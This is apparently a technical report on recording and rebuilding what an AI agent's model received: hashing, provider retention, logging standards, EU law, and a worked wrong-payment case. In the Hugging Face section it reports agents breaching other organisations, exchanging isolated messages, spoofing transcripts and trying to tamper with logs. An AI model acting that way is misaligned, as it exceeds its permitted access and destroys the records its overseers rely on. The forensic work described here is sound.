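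The harness can't reliably reproduce a model-written summary by recomputing it, so it has to save each summary as an event. Neither approach captures the provider's changes, so both need the full response.

An event log can also contain data that the model never received. In one Codex mode, the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls tools. The tools return their data to the program, and the model receives only the program's output. Rebuilding the context from the tool results would therefore include data the model never saw. Codex's tracing feature avoids this error by saving the raw requests and responses as well as the events. A separate program later rebuilds the conversation from the requests and responses alone, because data from the running tools is, in OpenAI's words, "not proof that the model saw the same bytes."

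An operator that prefers to recompute requests can store a hash of each one as sent, which takes 32 bytes per call. If the recomputed request has the same hash, it is exact. If not, the investigator knows not to rely on it but can't tell which part is wrong. Hashing each message separately would narrow the error down to one message.

### Storage for a session of 200 calls

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls and its input grows evenly from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, without compaction. The average input is 105,000 tokens, so full copies of all the requests contain 21 million tokens, or 84 MB at four bytes per token. Nearly all of this is repetition, because the last request contains all the distinct text, which takes up 0.8 MB.

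An operator can store text that repeats across requests only once by splitting each request into blocks, such as one block per message, and computing the SHA-256 hash of each block. The harness saves a block under its hash only if the store doesn't already have it. For each call, it saves the request's hashes in order. To read a request, an investigator fetches the listed blocks and joins them.

If each call adds one block, the lists grow from one hash on the first call to 200 on the last. Together they contain 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 hashes, or about 0.64 MB at 32 bytes each.

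| Method | Stored for 200 calls |
|---|---|
| Full copy of every request | 84 MB |
| Each block once, plus a list of hashes per call | 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 MB |
| Events only, for recomputing | About 0.8 MB |

The block method uses about 1/58 of the space of full copies and keeps all their content. Recomputing would save another 0.64 MB per session, which is a weak reason to risk an inexact reconstruction.

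The saving grows with the length of the session. If the context grows evenly, full copies of every request take up roughly N/2 times the space of the distinct text, where N is the number of calls, so a 20-call session would shrink by a factor of about ten at most. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, added a method of this kind to its testing software, Inspect. Together with a new form of compression, it made the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller and those of longer tasks smaller still, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*.

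A small change near the start of every request can undo much of the saving. Suppose the first block is a 10,000-token system prompt that includes the current time. The time changes on each call, so the store gets 200 nearly identical 40 KB blocks, about 8 MB in total. Tool definitions that the harness sends in a varying order have the same effect. It is better to put the time in its own block than to make all the blocks smaller. Smaller blocks would help up to a point, but if the harness hashed every 80-byte line separately, the lists for the session would contain about 1.05 million hashes and take up 33.6 MB.

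Compaction adds little storage with this method, because the harness stores one new block for the summary and stops listing the old ones. Clearing adds even less, because placeholders with the same wording share a block.

The method has two other weaknesses. A damaged block affects every request that lists it, so losing the system prompt's block would make the records of all 200 calls incomplete, whereas losing one full copy would affect only one call. The operator should therefore back up the blocks. The rebuilt request may also differ slightly from the original if the software stored the text with different spacing or field order. An investigator can check for this by comparing the rebuilt request's hash with a hash of the whole original request, computed before it was sent.

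### What existing formats contain

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many monitoring products accept its data. It represents each operation, such as one model call, as a "span" with a set of fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for model calls. It requires the operation name and the provider, and recommends recording the token counts, the model that answered and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

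Recording the messages, system instructions, tool definitions and tool results is optional, and software should leave them out by default because they are large and often sensitive. When the invoice agent pays the wrong account, the default record of that model call might show the model's name and an input of 61,000 tokens, but not the account number or the page it came from.

A span may be incomplete even when the operator turns message recording on. The messages must appear in the order the harness sent them, but the recording software may let operators filter or shorten them. An operator can also attach code that edits the messages before they are recorded, for example to remove customers' names, and the span then contains the edited version. If the span records the results of a document store search, which is optional, it should include at least each document's identifier and score, but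 doesn't have to include the text.

OpenTelemetry recommends that busy systems keep the messages in separate storage, with its own access controls, and put only a reference in the span. It hasn't yet defined a common form for the reference, so investigators may need the operator's help to find the messages. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 of the conventions also changed how messages are laid out, replacing a separate event for each message with fields that contain the whole history. Existing software should keep using the older layout unless someone switches it over, so two products may record the same conversation differently. The conventions were still in development in August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems.

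Inspect records more by default. For every model call, it has fields for the input messages, available tools, settings, output, number of retries and whether the answer came from a cache, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* shows. It also includes full copies of images unless the user turns this off. The messages are in Inspect's own format, and Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for failed calls, unless the user adds the option `--log-model-api`. Without that option, a tester can't use the log to see the exact request the provider received on a successful 150th call.

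Coding agents write session files mainly so that users can resume their work. Each line of a Codex session file has a time, a type and some data. One type records the session's identifier, working directory, provider and program version. Another records the model, approval policy and sandbox settings (the limits on what commands may touch) for each turn. Others contain messages and tool calls, and docs.rs' *toolpath-codex*, the documentation of an independent program that reads these files, lists a type for compactions. Together with the source code of the same version, these records are a good basis for recomputing the requests.

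Claude Code's session files are harder to use as evidence, partly because Anthropic calls their format internal and changes it between versions. Pearce also points out in *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* that the files store tool results inside lines of type "user". An investigator who collected every "user" line to find the person's requests would also collect the text of web pages, including any planted instructions.

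Transcript files may also be missing. The open-source monitoring project Apache SkyWalking reports in *Claude Code Adapter* that 330 of 345 sessions in one user's prompt history had no surviving transcript. In 12 of 41 session folders, the main agent's transcript was missing but its sub-agents' files remained. An investigator who found only those files could mistake a sub-agent's work for the whole session.

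Some monitoring products don't record Codex's requests. Langfuse, for example, reads the session file after each turn and builds its trace from that, so a match between the two is not further evidence of what the model received.

### A minimum record

*Agent Incident Forensics* proposes a list of what to record with each action, including the prompt after all changes, the exact model version, every setting that affects the output and the tool results. It warns against recording only a sample of calls, since a customer may complain about a call outside the sample. The list below combines its main items with the losses that provider-side edits, sub-agents and retries can cause.

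| Field | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Session, agent and parent agent | Shows whose context the record describes |
| Call number, attempt number and time in UTC | Puts calls and retries in order |
| All messages with their roles, including the system prompt and images | Gives the text and images as sent |
| Tool definitions, in the order sent | The model reads them as part of its input |
| Settings and headers | Show which provider features were on |
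| Model requested and model that answered | They may differ |
| Complete response, with the provider's request identifier | Contains token counts, compaction items and reports of clearing |
| Versions of the harness, configuration and prompt template | Allow an investigator to recompute the request |
| Each change to the context, with any summary and its prompt | Shows when and why text disappeared |
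| Raw tool results, with links to the shortened versions | Show whether the source or the harness caused an error |

The harness should save the request before sending it and the response when it arrives. If it waits until the call succeeds, a crash can leave no record of a request that the provider processed. If the call fails, the harness should also save the error message.

The post also recommends indexing the records by customer, transaction and document. Investigators often start with a complaint about one refund and don't know which session produced it. Without the index, they would have to search every session from that period.

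### Detecting changes to the record

Operators usually store the record themselves, and they may have a reason to change it after an incident. A coding agent may also be able to edit its own session file if the file is in a folder it can write to. Inspect's functions for editing scores save the old value, the author and the reason, but they write to an ordinary file, which someone can change by other means without recording any of this.

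A hash chain makes changes to the records detectable. The harness hashes each record and adds that hash to the next record before hashing that one. If someone changes record 57, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 58. *Agent Incident Forensics* estimates that the basic version takes about fifty lines of code.

Someone who controls the whole log can still change record 57 and recompute the hashes of records 57 to 200 in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will look intact. The operator therefore has to give a recent hash to someone else, such as a timestamping service, which receives only the hash and returns it with the time and the service's signature. Because each hash depends on all the earlier ones, a single timestamp covers the whole log up to that point.

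Suppose the operator gets a timestamp after every 50 calls. A later change to record 57 would alter the hashes of records 100, 150 and 200, so they would no longer match their timestamps. If someone cut the last ten of 200 records, the remaining 190 would still form a valid chain, but the timestamp for record 200 would show that more had existed. The operator could still change, without detection, any records made since the latest timestamp. The interval should therefore be short, and the harness should request a timestamp before any action that is hard to undo.

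A timestamp doesn't prove that the log was accurate when the harness wrote it, or that it is complete. If the harness never recorded a call, the chain of records shows no gap where the call should be. A dishonest operator could also keep two chains, one without the embarrassing calls, timestamp both and show only one.

Gaps in the event numbers are a poor test of whether a log is complete. When a new process resumes a Claude Code session, it starts its own event count, so a later event can have the same number as an earlier one or a lower number. Recording may also have been off for part of the time, because a project folder's settings can switch off Claude Code's log export unless the operator has fixed that setting centrally or the user set it at startup.

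The best test of the log's completeness is to compare it with a count that the operator doesn't control. If the harness recorded 200 calls and the provider's usage records show 203 for the same account and period, three calls are missing from the log. They might be retries, or requests from a sub-agent or a script that used the same account. If the provider still has its request identifiers, they would show which three are missing.

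## Who holds the record and how long it is kept

The record of one agent run may be split among the user's computer, the operator's or gateway's storage, the provider and the servers of the websites the agent visited. Each holder deletes its part on its own schedule, and a provider's request identifiers are useful only while the provider still has the records they refer to. Several of the default retention periods are 30 days, and some incidents in 2026 took longer than that to be discovered.

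### Session files on the user's computer

Claude Code deletes session transcripts from the user's computer after 30 days unless the user changes a setting, according to Anthropic's *claude directory*. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing The Register, wrote that users had lost conversations without warning. Anthropic replied that the limit was a security measure that had existed since launch and was mentioned in its documentation. The limit may also explain most of the missing transcripts that Apache SkyWalking reported.

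The clean-up runs when Claude Code starts, so an investigator should copy the folder before anyone opens the program again. Some older transcripts may survive, because recent versions keep sessions that the user started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop app, whatever their age, unless the company's central settings impose a limit. Claude Code also pauses the clean-up if it can't determine which retention period applies. A user can switch transcripts off or delete everything for one project with a single command, so a missing transcript is weak evidence that someone meant to hide something.

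Codex keeps its files in a folder called .codex, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* that archiving a session hides it from the list of recent sessions but keeps the full file. To remove the file, a user has to delete it by hand. This leaves an entry in Codex's database, which can show an investigator that the session once existed.

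A second copy may exist elsewhere. GitHub's command-line agent can sync sessions to the user's account, and GitHub states that deleting the local files doesn't affect the synced copies. For organisations, Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions that ran on employees' computers and makes them available through an interface for compliance staff. It keeps them for six years by default, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. An employer may therefore be able to retrieve a transcript long after it is gone from the employee's computer.

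### Copies at the provider

OpenAI's *Your data* describes two kinds of customer data that OpenAI keeps. The first is abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses and last up to 30 days by default. The second is data that a feature needs to work. By default, OpenAI stores each response from its main interface for at least 30 days so that a later request can refer to it, but an operator can turn this off in the request. Conversations that the operator creates as stored objects remain until the operator deletes them.

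OpenAI describes the logged content as "prompts and responses", which may mean the request as sent, so an investigator who wants the context the model received should ask for it explicitly.

Anthropic's documents give different default retention periods for API inputs and outputs. According to a June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes them within 30 days. According to its newer developer documentation, it does not retain them by default, except for certain models. The policy may have changed, or the newer page may leave out short-lived copies. An investigator should ask Anthropic what it still has instead of assuming the data is gone.

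Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven, if its safety systems flag the session as a violation of its usage policy. An agent that attacked another system is more likely to have been flagged than one that paid the wrong supplier, so the provider may keep the record of the attack for longer.

As of May 2026, Anthropic kept individual subscribers' Claude Code data for five years if they let it train models on their data and for 30 days if they didn't, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. It also kept a transcript for five years if the user used the `/feedback` command to report a problem, so investigators should ask users whether they sent a report at the time.

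### Zero data retention

Some business customers have a zero-data-retention contract, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. OpenAI has to approve each customer for this. It then leaves their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and ignores any request to store a response.

These contracts have gaps that can help an investigator. Anthropic's contract still lets customers use features that need storage, and the ordinary retention rules apply to that data. For example, Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days and data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days. It may also keep flagged sessions despite the contract.

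Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and it later extended the requirement to their successors. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. If a customer uses these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the cloud company holds the data.

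In August 2026, OpenAI began testing a different approach, called Private Safety Processing, with early customers, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. The system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal. The customer can keep the content on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted under keys that only the customer has, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*.

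Under zero retention without Private Safety Processing, the operator's log is the only copy of most requests, so nobody can check it against a provider copy. OpenAI would still have to decrypt any compaction items in that log.

Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may not be possible in such cases. They suggest that strict eligibility rules for zero retention could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. Those rules would do little to prevent mistakes by the agents of honest customers.

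| Holder | Material | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| User's computer | Claude Code transcripts | 30 days |
| User's computer | Codex session files | Until the user deletes them |
| Operator or gateway | Requests and responses, if it records them | Set by the operator |
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Stored responses | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI | Stored conversations | Until the operator deletes them |
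| Anthropic | API requests to its most capable models | 30 days |
| Anthropic | Other API requests | None, or up to 30 days in the older document |
| Anthropic | Flagged sessions | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, for an organisation | Transcripts of local Claude Code sessions | 6 years |
| Visited website | The agent's requests | Set by the website |

### How long discovery took in 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached other organisations during tests as far back as April. OpenAI published its first account of the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 21 July, eight days after the agents were last active there.

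| Incident | Agent's actions | Known or disclosed | Days between | Expiry of a 30-day copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 to 13 July | 21 July | 8 to 14 | 6 to 12 August |
| Medicare files | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 | 18 July |
| Anthropic's earliest test breaches | April | 30 July | 91 to 120 | 1 to 30 May |

Anthropic may have found its breaches before it disclosed them, so the last row shows the longest discovery could have taken. The 30-day column is hypothetical, because the agents were the companies' own and both companies may keep those records longer than their customers' data. But if a customer's agent had opened the Medicare files and the customer had relied on a 30-day log, the log would have expired at least two weeks before anyone knew to look for it.

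Even an operator that discovers an incident promptly has little time to save the records. Thirty-day copies of the Hugging Face run would have expired at least two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings on 26 August. An operator should copy its own records as soon as it suspects an incident, and ask the provider in writing to preserve its copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep data past their deletion periods when the law requires it, so a court order is stronger than a written request. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* notes this exception for API logs.

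Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed. This works only if the initial period is longer than it takes to discover a problem. Thirty days was probably too short in two of the three cases above, while six months would have been enough for all three. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent handles money, uses someone's accounts or reads dangerous material. Operators can't always predict which agents will cause trouble, though, so the default period matters more.

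Storage costs are a weak reason to delete records early. Storing each block of text once takes 1.44 MB per session, as worked out earlier, so an operator running 1,000 long sessions a day would need about 260 GB to keep six months of them, which fits on one ordinary disk.

### What the Hugging Face investigators had

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was therefore both operator and provider, and no customer had a second copy of what the agents received.

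Hugging Face had the main outside record. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the company recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. Like any action log, this record can't show which messages from other agents were in a model's context when it chose an action.

Outsiders depended on OpenAI for that. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first account to say that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to validate its understanding of what the models did on its own network and Hugging Face's. It said that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, would assess the models' behaviour.

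METR sent two people and Redwood sent one. They worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read in six days. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If all three investigators had worked on site for all six days, eight hours a day, each would have had to read about eight messages a minute to get through them, without opening any transcripts. Their findings must therefore rest largely on samples, searches or automated reading. These methods can reasonably find common patterns, but they can miss a rare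 message that changed what one agent did.

According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the team, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents also tried to tamper with logs. The transcripts therefore needed checking against a record that the agents couldn't reach.

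OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events fell in that week, and the investigators say they focused "mostly" on it. But they were poorly placed to judge whether runs or instructions from before 7 July had shaped what the agents did.

OpenAI also redacted parts of the report. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust their judgment. Some redactions are visible and minor. For example, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage that gives an agent's reasons for refusing to take part, with only an account name removed.

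Another reader there called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the powers of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The terms did not silence the Hugging Face investigators, who published 91 pages against 37 in OpenAI's own report. But they needed OpenAI's permission to visit, which it could have refused.

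METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Ideally, METR would have independent researchers run these investigations, or at least review them. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) plans more monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

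### The conflict with privacy

A complete record of an agent's input contains everything the agent read, which may include passwords, medical details, private email and other people's names. Claude Code saves its transcripts as plain text, so if a command prints a password, anyone who can open the transcript can read it. If an operator keeps six months of transcripts, a thief who gets access could read all six months.

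Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain either a redacted log or only the parts that reveal nothing about users, and that investigators be able to ask for the complete log. They don't prescribe a redaction method, and the choice of method can determine whether the redacted log is still useful.

Suppose the invoice agent paid an account, and the log contains one account number in the user's message and another on a web page. If someone blacks out all the numbers, a reader can't tell which account the agent paid. A keyed hash avoids this. The software hashes each number with a secret key and replaces the number with a short label made from the hash, so the same number always gets the same label. The redacted log might then show "account 7f3a" in the user's message, and "account c21e" on the web page and in the payment, so a reader can tell that the agent paid the account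 on the page without seeing its number.

An ordinary hash would not protect the account holder, because a computer could recover a short account number by trying every possibility. If the hash uses a secret key, only the person who holds the key can do this. That person can also help the investigation by computing the keyed hash of a suspect's account number and checking whether it appears in the log.

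A keyed hash gives the same number two different labels when it is written with and without a space, unless the software first puts both in a standard form. If the agent miscopied one digit, the two labels look unrelated, and the reader may think the agent invented the account. The software also has to find every sensitive item, which is easy for account numbers and hard for a sentence that identifies a patient by her job and village. Redaction can remove evidence if a planted instruction is inside a field that the software replaces. Someone should therefore keep the unredacted original.

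The original can be kept as a sealed copy, an encrypted log whose key is held by someone other than the company that stores it. OpenAI's storage under customers' keys works like this, and Anthropic offers eligible organisations a similar option. This protects the customer from the provider's staff, but it is less useful when the customer is under investigation, because the customer can withhold or destroy the key. An operator could instead split the key into three parts, held by itself, an outside lawyer and an auditor, so that any two holders can open the log. Destroying all three parts at the end of the retention period would make every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups.

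An operator can also limit who can read the log and record each access. For its most capable models, Anthropic states that none of its staff can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read one in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic uses this system to catch misuse by customers, but an operator could apply the same rules to incident investigations.

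Since the public can't check conclusions drawn from confidential logs, Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or regularly reporting trends to an oversight body. They also note that no secure system yet exists for sharing detailed incident data between organisations, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it. Companies are also unsure of their legal position, and some may decide it is safer not to keep logs.

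### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules on logs, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The rules would probably cover an agent that ranks résumés, but usually not one that pays invoices or edits code.

The Act's "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market, which for an agent product is normally the operator. The "deployer" is the company that uses the system. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally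 within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The provider must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. Until then, the Act gives European operators little guidance on how long to keep an agent's logs.

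Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, developers who signed up would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", with an analysis of the root cause. The quoted text does not specify which logs to keep, so a developer whose logs had expired could meet that wording with a report that gave little detail.

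None of these provisions requires a company to keep the model's full input. Article 12 lists purposes that the logs must serve, but it names specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Logs for those systems must include the input data that led to a match. The operator of a résumé-ranking agent could therefore argue that it complies by recording the time, the candidate and the score for each decision. If someone later found that a candidate's website had served the agent a false résumé, the log would not contain the text the model had read.

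## Rebuilding the context of one model call from partial records

Most operators aren't legally required to keep a model's full input, so an investigator often has to rebuild it from a session log, some settings files and whatever records the provider still has. For example, Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email, on a test machine. They copied the disk before and after each action and compared the copies to learn which files record what. The session transcripts were the richest source, but OpenClaw doesn't store the context it assembles for each call, so an investigator can only approximate it.

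### Choosing the call

The investigator starts with the harmful action and finds the model response that requested it. If a sub-agent requested the action, the investigator rebuilds the sub-agent's context. OpenClaw's sub-agent transcripts list the main agent's instructions under the role "user", so the investigator has to check who started the sub-agent before attributing an instruction to a person.

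Rebuilding the context of one call may not be enough, because the text that explains an action can appear and disappear many steps earlier. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method for finding faults in how harnesses manage context. A model scans the whole run for points where relevant information appeared, changed or came up again. It then reviews the run in segments, keeping notes, and rebuilds the context at the decisions that matter. In an incident, the calls to rebuild are usually the one that caused the harm, the last one whose context still contained the missing text, and any summarising call in between.

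### Collecting the parts

Before collecting anything, the investigator should list every part the input ought to contain, because it is easy to overlook a part that left no trace. For most agents, the list includes:

- text the provider adds
- the system prompt, with the values that filled its template
- tool definitions, in order
- instruction and memory files, and any reminders the harness inserts
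- the latest summary and the messages since
- images, and the model's earlier reasoning
- settings that switch on provider features

Ezell and colleagues give a longer checklist of 18 kinds of information, including the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Gruber and Hilgert show how to recover several of these parts from OpenClaw. OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its configuration, so the latest backup from before the incident is probably the one in force at the time. Its daily log may list the tools available to the model. These entries don't name a session, but they usually appear just after a run starts, so an investigator can match them to a session by time. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts, so an investigator should copy them before restarting it.

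Memory files are harder to reconstruct because they change as the agent works. If the agent read or wrote a file during the session, the transcript contains the text as it was then. The transcript does not record edits a user makes to the same file in a text editor. OpenClaw sometimes records the names and lengths of the files it put into the system prompt. An investigator can compare the length of a recovered version with the recorded length, although the record may describe a later state.

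### Putting the parts in order and applying the edits

Each entry in an OpenClaw transcript has its own identifier and its parent's. An investigator can follow these links back from the harmful call to put the conversation in order without relying on the order of lines in the file. The investigator then applies every recorded edit up to that call, such as a compaction or a clearing, using the code of the version that was running.

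That code may have undocumented bugs. Anthropic described a bug in Claude Code that repeatedly dropped the model's earlier reasoning from requests, which users noticed as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests. A reconstruction of one of those requests based on the intended behaviour would have included reasoning that the model didn't receive.

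The bug showed up in the usage figures, because a change to early text stops the provider from reusing its stored computation. If the number of reused tokens drops sharply between two calls a minute apart, the harness or the provider may have made an edit that isn't in the log.

### Labelling each part

Each part of the rebuilt input needs a label that tells readers how the investigator obtained it.

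| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Someone saved this text during the run | A tool result in the session log |
| Recomputed | The original code produced it again from recorded inputs | Tool definitions from the installed version |
| Refetched | Someone obtained it from the source afterwards | Today's copy of a web page |
| Inferred | Other evidence points to it | A configuration chosen by its date |
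| Missing | The input contained it, but nobody has the text | The provider's own instructions |

A conclusion that depends on several parts is only as reliable as the weakest of them. Refetched text is weak evidence of what the model received unless something ties it to the run, such as a matching hash.

The investigator shouldn't use "missing" for text that the evidence shows was not in the input. For example, the session log may contain a user's instruction that a compaction removed before the harmful call. The investigator should describe that instruction as recorded in the log and absent from the input.

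### The token-count check

Providers report how many input tokens each call used, and the investigator can compare that number with the token count of the rebuilt input. If the reported number is several thousand tokens higher, the rebuild probably lacks something large, such as a tool result, a set of tool definitions or hidden instructions. If it is lower, the rebuild probably includes text that the harness or provider had removed.

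The investigator first has to work out the size of the full input from the token counts in the response. Anthropic counts tokens read from the cache, tokens written to it, and all other input tokens separately, and "input_tokens" covers only the last group. In the Cursor forum thread *Discrepancies between cursor-CLI `usage` and billing*, a reply to Mark_Lemay explains a call where that field was 7. The other two counts were 147,695 and 39,331, so the full input was 187,033 tokens. This sum is too high if the provider ran a web search during the call, because it can count the same text several times.

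The provider's own counting service is best for the recount. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a count of the plain text can leave out message structure, tools, images and files. OpenAI says its service returns "the exact count the model will receive", including the tokens that mark roles and message boundaries. The harness's own figure may be rougher. For example, Claude Code estimates its context size from the number of characters if its gateway has no counting service, according to Anthropic's *llm gateway protocol*.

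The recount must use the same model and settings as the original call. According to Anthropic's *Token counting*, the same text comes to roughly 30 percent more tokens on models since Claude Opus 4.7 than on earlier ones. Recounting a 130,000-token input with an older model would therefore give about 100,000 tokens, and the difference would look like 30,000 tokens of hidden text. OpenAI has a deprecated setting that drops the oldest items when a conversation is too long. If the original call dropped items this way, a recount without the setting would include text the model never received.

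The check has several limits:

- **Estimates.** In a May 2026 copy of the same page, Anthropic described its count as an estimate that could differ slightly from the real number. The newer page omits that note but doesn't promise an exact count.
- **Provider's additions.** According to the May copy, the count could include tokens that Anthropic adds automatically. If a provider adds the same hidden text to the recount and the original call, subtracting one from the other cancels it out. A gap of zero therefore doesn't prove that the provider added nothing.
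- **Unsupported requests.** Anthropic's service rejects requests that use most of its server-run tools, such as web search, and images given as web addresses. The investigator can submit the image itself, but for most server-run tools only the original response has a count.
- **Images.** OpenAI counts an image by its size and level of detail, so a replacement of the same size gives the same count.
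- **Earlier reasoning.** Some Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns by default and others don't. Claude Code's request files omit it, so a large gap may be the model's own reasoning instead of hidden instructions.

Matching token counts don't prove that the rebuilt input is the same as the original, since two different account numbers can have the same number of tokens. Comparing counts can reveal a missing page but can't confirm that the digits on a page are right.

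It helps to calculate the gap for several calls in the same session. A gap that stays about the same from the first call onwards probably comes from something the provider adds every time. If the gap jumps at one call, the investigator should look there for the missing text.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a user tells the invoice agent: "Pay invoice 1187. If the bank details on the supplier's website differ from the invoice, ask me before you pay." The message is 28 tokens long. The agent opens the invoice, which lists an account ending in 4471, and at 11:05 fetches the supplier's page, which lists one ending in 9026. It then works on other invoices. After call 22, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary. At 13:40, in call 31, the agent pays $8,400 to the account ending in 9026. A week later the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, and its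 website now lists the account ending in 4471.

The session log is intact and includes the summary, but nobody saved the requests. The investigator rebuilds the input to call 31 as follows.

| Part | Evidence | Label | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's added text | None | Missing | Unknown |
| System prompt | Operator's dated template and stored values | Recomputed | 3,100 |
| Tool definitions | Code of the installed version | Recomputed | 4,200 |
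| Summary written after call 22 | Session log | Recorded | 1,900 |
| Messages and tool results from calls 23 to 30 | Session log | Recorded | 14,600 |
| Total | | | 23,800 |

The provider reported 24,140 tokens for call 31, 340 more than the rebuilt input. On call 1, the rebuilt input was the system prompt, the tools and the user's request, 7,328 tokens in all. The provider reported 7,663, a gap of 335. For calls 23 to 30, the gap stayed between 333 and 341. These gaps are consistent with the provider adding about 340 tokens of its own text to every call. If call 31 had also included the user's request, the gap would have been about 365. The web page (2,600 tokens) and the invoice (900 tokens) are both too large to fit in the gap.

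The investigator then searches the whole log for the number ending in 9026. Before the summary, it appears only in the result from the supplier's page. In the rebuilt input to call 31, it appears only in the summary. The other account number is not in that input.

The summary contains "Invoice 1187: $8,400", the full account number and the label "[src-2]". The harness assigns these labels to inputs but didn't save the table matching each label to its input. If it numbers only tool results, src-2 is the web page. If it also counts the user's message, src-2 is the invoice, which lists the other account.

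| Statement | Can the investigator make it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid the account ending in 9026 | Yes | Recorded tool call |
| The fetching tool returned that number at 11:05 | Yes | Recorded tool result |
| The number reached call 31 through the summary | Yes | Its only occurrence in the rebuilt input |
| Call 31 didn't include the user's request to ask first | Yes, as an inference | The harness's code, supported by the token counts |
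| The summary cites the web page as its source | No | Nothing links src-2 to a record |
| The supplier's site showed everyone the wrong number | No | The refetched page is different, and no copy exists of what other visitors saw |
| The agent would have asked if it had had the request | No | The records can't show this |

The investigator should also rebuild call 3, the first call after the agent fetched the page. Its input included the request, the invoice and the page, and the model responded by moving on to the next invoice. The user had asked to be consulted before payment, so the agent hadn't yet broken her instruction, but it had missed an early chance to raise the mismatch. The model also had the request in its input when it wrote the summary, but the summary omitted it.

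The finding could read:

At 13:40 the agent paid $8,400 to an account ending in 9026. The fetching tool had received that account number from the supplier's web address at 11:05, and a later summary carried it into the input to the payment call. The user had told the agent to ask her before paying if the website and the invoice disagreed, which they did. Her instruction was in the input until the summary replaced it, and our reconstruction indicates that it was not in the input to the payment call. About 340 tokens of that input remain unidentified. We do not know what the website showed other visitors at 11:05.

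"The agent ignored the user's instruction" would be wrong, because the model very probably didn't have the instruction in its context when it made the payment. "The supplier published the wrong account number" would also be unjustified, because the number could have come from an intruder or from a page served only to agents.

### Citations without a table

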